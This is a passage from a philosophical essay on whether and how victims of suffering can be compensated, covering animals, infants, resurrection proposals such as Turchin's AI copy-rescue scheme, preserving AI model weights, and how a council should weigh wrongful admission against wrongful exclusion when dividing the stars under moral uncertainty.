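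Giving animals goods that they can already enjoy avoids both problems. A resurrected newt could live in a warm pond with plenty of food and no predators. If this gave it enough extra good, it would reach its baseline while remaining a newt, although it would never know that it had been compensated. The identity problem is therefore a problem for accounts on which the animal must understand its suffering. It is a problem for compensation as well only if Velleman is right that the value of a creature's moments cannot be added together unless the creature can care about its life as a whole.

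### Infants and damaged minds

Infants may understand no more of their suffering than many animals do, but they remain the same individuals as they grow up. A newborn who has surgery without anaesthetic and becomes a healthy adult can be compensated for the pain even though she does not remember it. Velleman's argument seems to allow this, because a baby can come to care about its life without becoming a different kind of creature.

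A baby who dies, like the newt, could be compensated only in an afterlife. Dougherty argues that if God can let babies develop after death, God can do the same for animals. But Graves and colleagues note that the philosopher Richard Swinburne has considered the possibility that babies who die will cease to exist because they are not suited to heaven. If that happened, nobody could compensate them.

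People with severe brain damage can often still benefit. A torture victim who has lost most of her memories may enjoy music and company, and her carers can improve her life even if they can't explain to her what the improvement is for. Graves and colleagues quote the philosopher Tom Regan on the children of Willowbrook, a New York institution where researchers carried out horrific experiments. The children could not read or make moral choices, but what people did to them still mattered to them. Someone in a permanent coma cannot benefit.

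If a cure became possible, whether the torture victim could be compensated would depend on what it restored. If doctors repaired her brain and her old memories and character returned, she could receive compensation and perhaps understand it. But suppose the torture had erased every trace of them, and new brain tissue gave her body a new personality. Someone who thinks we are living organisms would say the victim had recovered. On Parfit's view, we would have a reason to doubt that benefits to the new personality could do much to compensate for what the old one suffered.

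### Fedorov's duty to the dead

For those who have died, compensation depends on whether they can live again. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), an Orthodox Christian, taught that people owe their lives to their ancestors and have a duty to resurrect them with the help of science. In what he called the common task, each generation would bring back its parents, who would help to bring back theirs, until everyone who had ever lived was alive again.

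Fedorov disliked the usual idea of progress because it lets later generations enjoy what earlier ones suffered and died for. His complaint is much like the objection from the separateness of persons. A descendant's happiness may give an ancestor's sacrifice a purpose, but it doesn't benefit the ancestor.

Fedorov hoped that scientists could resurrect the dead by gathering their scattered particles. But the same particle may have belonged to many people, and gathering particles would not show how to arrange them. If a person's memories and character matter more than their atoms, scientists would need information that has probably disappeared for almost everyone who has died.

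Resurrecting victims would make it possible to compensate them, but would not be enough by itself. If everyone came back to an equally good life, someone who had died under torture would still need something more to make up for that suffering.

### Turchin's plan to rescue past minds

In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin proposes a way to help the dead that requires no record of who they were. Turchin once heard screams from a burning house, where a girl died behind barred windows, and wondered what anyone could do about pain that was already over.

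The proposal relies on a person not knowing which of several identical copies they are. If someone put each of a hundred identical copies of a person in a closed box, with ninety-nine boxes red on the outside and one green, each copy should think there is a 99% chance that its own box is red. Turchin applies the same reasoning to a person's *next* moment. If a thousand copies of that moment exist in one place and one exists in another, the person should expect to find themselves where the thousand are.

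The rescue would work as follows:

1. A person is suffering at a certain moment.
2. A benevolent AI, far more intelligent than humans and perhaps in another time or universe, creates 1,000 versions of the person's next moment. Each version remembers the suffering, but the pain has stopped or greatly eased.
3. The person now has 1,001 possible next moments and is in severe pain in only one of them. Turchin concludes that the person should expect relief with a probability of about 0.999.
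4. The AI gives the relieved copies increasingly happy lives, and may later merge some of them to save computing power.
5. The original goes on suffering, so the AI repeats the process for each new moment of pain.

An earlier version of the plan involved copying the suffering moment itself. Turchin changed it after critics objected that this would create more suffering.

The AI would not know who suffered in the past, so it would generate minds at random until it had covered every possible one. Many such AIs in different universes would share the work. Turchin assumes that every possible universe exists, that AIs wanting to torture people are rare, and that identity over time depends only on memory. On this view, a later moment with the right memories continues an earlier one, even if nothing in the earlier moment caused it. Turchin accepts that the plan fails if people have souls or if identity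 requires a continuous stream of consciousness.

Suppose a torture lasts ten hours and the AI makes just one relieved copy at the end of each hour. Turchin gives a similar example with ten seconds, and halves the chance of still being the original with each copy. The last column of this table instead gives equal weight to everyone who remembers the first hour.

| Hours the original has suffered | Relieved copies | Chance of being the original, by halving | Chance, counting everyone equally |
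|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

Turchin says elsewhere that a person's chance of being a certain kind of copy depends on how many copies of that kind there are. That suggests the chance of continued suffering after ten hours is 1 in 11, not 1 in 1,024. With thousands of copies, both methods would make that chance very small.

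But the first column would be the same if the AI had done nothing. If Turchin's assumptions are right, the copies change what a sufferer should *expect*, but however many the AI makes, someone is still tortured for all ten hours without a break.

The copies may not even give the sufferer hope. The girl in the fire had never heard of the plan to make them. Someone who believed in the plan might find some comfort during the pain, but it would come from the belief and would be the same if no AI ever made the copies.

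If the copies are different people from the original, the plan gives happy lives to strangers with false memories of being tortured. Their happiness might outweigh the suffering, but it would not compensate the victim. If a copy continues the victim's life, as Turchin believes, its happiness could help to compensate for the hours before it was made, but not for the later hours, which that copy never went through.

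The plan looks better once the torture is over. Suppose the victim dies after the tenth hour and the AI creates a happy continuation of the victim's last moment. On Turchin's view of identity, the person who endured all ten hours now has a future in which they can be compensated. But this is resurrection, and the copies of the victim from earlier hours add nothing to it. Turchin describes rescue and resurrection as basically the same procedure, but only resurrection could help the person who suffered to the end.

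The random method makes even this doubtful. By generating every possible mind, the AI would also create minds that remember tortures nobody went through, unless every possible torture has happened somewhere. If a mind matched the girl in the fire, the match would be a coincidence, because nothing about her would have caused the AI to create that mind. Someone who thinks memory must come from the original experience would say that this mind does not remember the fire.

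Turchin also considers sending a tiny robot into the past through a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut through space and time. The robot would multiply, hide in people's brains and switch off unbearable pain. This would prevent suffering rather than compensate for it, but Turchin concedes that it would save the past of a similar world, not our own.

### Keeping digital minds

If an AI system could suffer, it might be easier to bring back than a dead human, because its developers can store exact copies of its files. In 2022, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman proposed that developers keep enough information about the most advanced AI systems for people to revive them later and improve their existence. Ideally, they said, developers would save the full state of each running copy when they shut it down.

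In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it was exploring ways to let past models pursue their interests. Keeping the weights means the models could still be benefited later, but Anthropic did not promise compensation, and its commitment leaves open whether the models have any experiences.

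What developers should store so that they can compensate an AI later depends on who the victim would be. Developers can run thousands of separate conversations on one set of weights, and an ordinary conversation does not change the weights. If the whole model is the individual that matters, saving its weights may be enough. But if a single conversation could contain a being that suffers, running the weights again would start a new conversation with no trace of the old one. To benefit that being, developers would also need the text of its conversation or a record of its state when the conversation ended.

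## How much should this weigh in choices that cannot be reversed?

Suppose a council is dividing distant stars among groups with different values, and nobody can take back a group's share once its ships have left. One more group asks for a share. It might fill its stars with happy lives, or with beings it uses as tools and leaves to suffer.

The council could mistakenly give a share to a group that goes on to create great suffering (*wrongful admission*) or refuse a share to a group that would have used it well (*wrongful exclusion*). Many people would think wrongful admission is worse because nobody can undo the suffering.

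### Two mistakes of the same size

To test this, suppose a terrible group would create 100 units of suffering and an acceptable one would create 100 units of happiness. If the council refuses, the stars stay empty. The units measure the intensity and duration of experiences, but not how much they matter morally, because the five positions below disagree about that.

Whatever the council decides, it also has a reserve that will produce 150 units of happiness for whoever receives it. Half of any suffering falls on victims who die before anyone can reach them. The victims would never have existed without the group, so their baseline is the same life without the suffering. We can suppose that life is neutral, at 0.

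| Position | After wrongful admission | After wrongful exclusion | Worse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness can freely outweigh suffering | Total of 50, instead of 150 | Total of 150, instead of 250 | Neither |
| Only a good to the victim can compensate | 50 units of suffering stay uncompensated | Nobody has suffered | Admission, if uncompensated suffering counts for more than lost happiness |
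| Nothing compensates across time | All 100 units stay uncompensated | Nobody has suffered | Admission, on the same condition |
| No happiness outweighs suffering beyond a threshold | No reserve is large enough, if the suffering is beyond the threshold | Only happiness is lost | Admission, if the suffering is beyond the threshold |
| A life can defeat suffering only if the victim survives | At least 50 units stay undefeated | Nobody has suffered | Depends on how much the survivors' lives defeat and how much the rest counts |

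In the first row, the reserve's 150 units of happiness exceed the 100 units of suffering but don't make up for them, because the reserve would have produced that happiness anyway. The world is still 100 units worse than if the council had refused, just as the being in the running example stayed 10 below its baseline however pleasant its later years were.

Compensation also uses up resources. To bring the survivors back to 0, the council must give them 50 units that other people would have enjoyed. If the survivors are so damaged that it takes two units from the reserve to raise their happiness by one, helping them uses 100 and leaves only 50 for everyone else. The council would then have too little left to compensate for a second mistake of the same kind.

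If wellbeing at one time cannot make up for suffering at another, the council has no reason to spend the reserve on compensation. But this position also counts against acceptable groups, because even good lives contain some moments of unrelieved pain. It would count equally against the council members' plans for their own stars.

Defeat requires time and care, and nobody can guarantee it in advance. If the survivors' lives defeated all 50 units of their suffering, and the other 50 units counted in full, the world would be 50 units worse than if the council had refused, so wrongful admission would be the smaller mistake. Adams would not accept this reasoning, because she thought horrors that God left undefeated would make human life a bad bet.

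### Lost happiness is lost for good

These results hold even though nobody can undo the suffering, because nobody can recover the lost happiness either. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes an existential catastrophe as irreversibly depriving humanity of a potentially grand future. If space stays uninhabited for a billion years, later generations cannot go back and fill those years with happy lives.

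Whether only the victims of wrongful admission need compensation depends on who would have enjoyed the happiness lost through wrongful exclusion. If the group's members are already alive and would have enjoyed it themselves, exclusion leaves them 100 units below their baseline, and on Nozick's measure they need as much compensation as people who have suffered 100 units. The two mistakes differ in this respect only if the happiness would have gone to beings who now will never exist, since nobody can owe them compensation. Even then, a total utilitarian would say that the world has lost just as much. Anyone who argues on these grounds that wrongful admission is worse must therefore also claim that failing to create happy beings matters less because it leaves nobody worse off.

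Another argument is that suffering matters more than happiness. Suppose each unit of suffering matters *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, and *p* is the probability that the group is terrible. The expected value of admission is then 100(1 − *p*) − 100*wp*, and the value of exclusion is 0. Admission is better if *p* is less than 1/(1 + *w*). The council should therefore accept any risk below 50% if suffering and happiness count equally, but only risks below 25% if suffering counts three times as much.

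A third argument is that the council wrongs the victims by admitting the group. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, devotes a chapter to the claim that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so brings about suffering. A council that knowingly accepts a serious risk of torture for extra happiness treats its possible victims much as Shiffrin's rich man treated Unlucky, and compensating them later would not justify the decision. But the group would do the torturing, so the council's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. If the group lied convincingly about its plans, the council may have made a terrible mistake without wronging anyone.

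Exclusion can also wrong an acceptable group, which loses its share because of something it was never going to do. If Nozick was right that we must compensate people we ban from driving because they have epilepsy, the council may owe something to the groups it turns away.

### When exclusion causes suffering

The council might need weapons and surveillance to keep the group away from its stars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) accepts that planning for space should consider the risk of great suffering. But it warns that using this risk to argue against cosmic diversity comes close to arguing against diversity itself, and so is open to totalitarian tendencies.

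The council might also exclude something valuable because most of its members don't understand it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note that a majority could ban goods that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compares this to bans on psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best goods money can buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view.

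Suppose excluding the group causes 20 units of suffering, whether or not the group is terrible. The table shows the highest risk the council should accept.

| Weight of suffering compared with happiness | Highest acceptable risk if exclusion causes no suffering | Highest acceptable risk if exclusion causes 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% |
| 99 | 1% | 21% |

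In the last column, the acceptable risk never falls below 20%, because any extra weight also applies to the suffering that exclusion causes. The threshold view gives the same 20% limit if both kinds of suffering are beyond the threshold. If only the group's suffering is beyond it, the council should refuse at any risk above zero under this view.

Even people who give priority to suffering may therefore have reason not to exclude others. Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's edition of the essay, Tomasik put the probability at about 70%, leaving aside happiness and the possibility of compromise. But Tomasik recommended not opposing other people's dreams of a spacefaring future, and working to make that future better if it happens.

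### How a tiny share could spoil the future

So far, we have assumed that the harm from a terrible group is proportional to the suffering it creates. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the 2025 series that contains the essay on compromise, examines views on which a very small amount of suffering can do much more damage. On these views, the future's value has an upper limit, so each extra good adds less than the one before.

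The result depends on when we apply the limit. We could subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the limit to the difference, which Forethought calls joint aggregation. Or we could apply the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then combine the results. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1, and that *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(*x* + 1).

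| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint aggregation | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate aggregation | 0.41 | 0.83 |

On separate aggregation, the smaller world is better because the single bad cancels more than half the value of the ten goods.

The effect is much larger in a civilisation spread over 10²² stars. Suppose that a very good society around a single star achieves more than half of all possible value. If goods and bads count symmetrically, an equally bad society around one star would reach more than half of the greatest possible disvalue. Even if the societies around every other star were wonderful, that one would bring the future's total value below half of the possible maximum. If there is no limit on how bad the future can be, enough suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness.

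On such a view, wrongly excluding a group might lose almost no value once the future already contained plenty of happiness, while wrongly admitting one could be disastrous. But the loss from admitting a group would then depend on how many happy people lived in other galaxies, which seems irrelevant to how bad its victims' suffering is. Joint aggregation also has the strange result that a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, yet adding a very good society around one more star would make that future mostly great.

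Wrongful admission could also be worse because suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness. If the resources for 100 units of happiness could instead create 1,000 units of suffering, the council should accept only risks below about 9%, even if suffering and happiness matter equally. Forethought worries especially about threats. In one example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives up some of his resources. A group with a small share of the future could do great damage by carrying out such threats, but denying it any share might give it more reason to make them.

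### Acting without knowing which position is right

The council might be unsure which of the five positions is correct. If it acts only on the one it finds most likely, it will ignore even a 49% chance that another position is right and the stakes are enormous.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend weighing each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is true. If two theories are equally likely, the one on which the choice matters more has more influence. They compare this with the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Even if this seemed unlikely, it was reasonable to take it seriously before anyone had done the calculations, because so much was at stake.

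A threshold view can take this too far. Suppose the group has a 10% chance of being terrible, and the council is 99% sure that happiness can freely outweigh suffering. On that view, the expected value of admission is 90 − 10 = 80. But if the council treats the other 1% as a view on which torture is infinitely bad, the expected value becomes negative infinity. The result would be the same if the council gave the threshold view only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

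MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this problem *fanaticism*. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should lie, but thinks there is a 1% chance that lying is absolutely wrong. If absolute wrongness is infinitely bad, that 1% chance outweighs the ten lives.

Doug could avoid the problem by giving the absolutist view no credence, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held such views. They also point out that Doug should give some credence to a view on which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the ten people. Both options might then be infinitely wrong, and the calculation gives no answer. Similarly, the council might think there is a small chance that excluding an innocent group is absolutely wrong.

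Their main reply is that factual uncertainty creates the same problem. For example, there may be a tiny chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and that only churchgoers can enter. They think whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably also work for moral theories, but they know of no wholly satisfactory solution.

They also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings, which order the options without measuring how much worse one is than another, and combining the theories with the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. If the council treated all five positions this way and had only two options, it would choose the one that ranked higher under positions holding more than half its credence. A tiny credence in the threshold view would no longer dominate, but the council would again be ignoring how much was at stake.

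Their last suggestion is to be uncertain about how the theories' scales compare. Suppose the council gives each option two scores and uses the second only to break ties. On the threshold view, admission scores (−10, 90), because the 10% chance of 100 units of extreme suffering counts in the first score. The council would normally count the utilitarian's 80 in the second score, giving (0, 80). But it could give some credence to a version of utilitarianism on which all happiness and suffering matter as much as torture does on the threshold view. On that version, admission scores (80, 0). Admission wins if the council's credence in this version is more than an eighth of its credence in the threshold view.

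This gives the intuitive answer in Doug's case, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that the ordinary comparison seems more plausible. The remedy also lets whichever unlikely views affect the first score determine the decision, so it changes which views can dominate but doesn't prevent domination.

High stakes can favour creating happiness too. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as more lives are at stake, weighing theories by expected value pushes us towards the recommendations of the Total and Critical Level views, even if we think those views are unlikely. Total utilitarians hold the Total view, and Critical Level views count only the wellbeing in each life above a certain level. Anyone who wants a small credence in the threshold view to decide the matter therefore needs to explain why a small credence in these views shouldn't decide it instead.

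*Better Futures* shows how much can depend on the way we compare theories. It considers three equally likely views and four possible futures. The "common-sense utopia" is a very good society confined to our solar system.

| | No limit on good or bad | Limits on both | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
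| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which we can take to be the worst future. If we average the numbers in the table, weighted by these probabilities, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333.

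But the first and third views both count suffering without limit, so perhaps the worst future should be equally bad on both. We can make it so by multiplying every number in the first column by 10,000. The cautious option then scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Forethought also finds this reversal, and reports that under a third, statistical method the two options score almost the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

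The council can avoid some of this uncertainty by looking for options that do well under several positions. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, argues that many value systems could plausibly prioritize avoiding astronomical amounts of suffering. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* similarly finds common ground in the wish to stay well away from the worst outcomes. The council could admit the group on condition that it never creates severe suffering. An acceptable group would lose little by agreeing, although the two sides might disagree about which beings can suffer.

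Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make such agreements very hard to break, and recommends trying hard to prevent threats even if this requires significant sacrifices. Suppose the group has a 20% chance of being terrible, but an enforceable agreement would stop a terrible group nine times out of ten. The agreement would then reduce the risk to 2%. If excluding the group causes no suffering, admitting it without the agreement is better only if suffering counts less than four times as much as happiness. With the agreement, admitting it is better as long as suffering counts less than 40 times as much, even if a terrible group that the agreement stops creates no happiness. Someone who accepts the threshold view would still object to the remaining 2%, unless excluding the group carried at least as great a risk of extreme suffering, for example because the group would go to war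 for a share.
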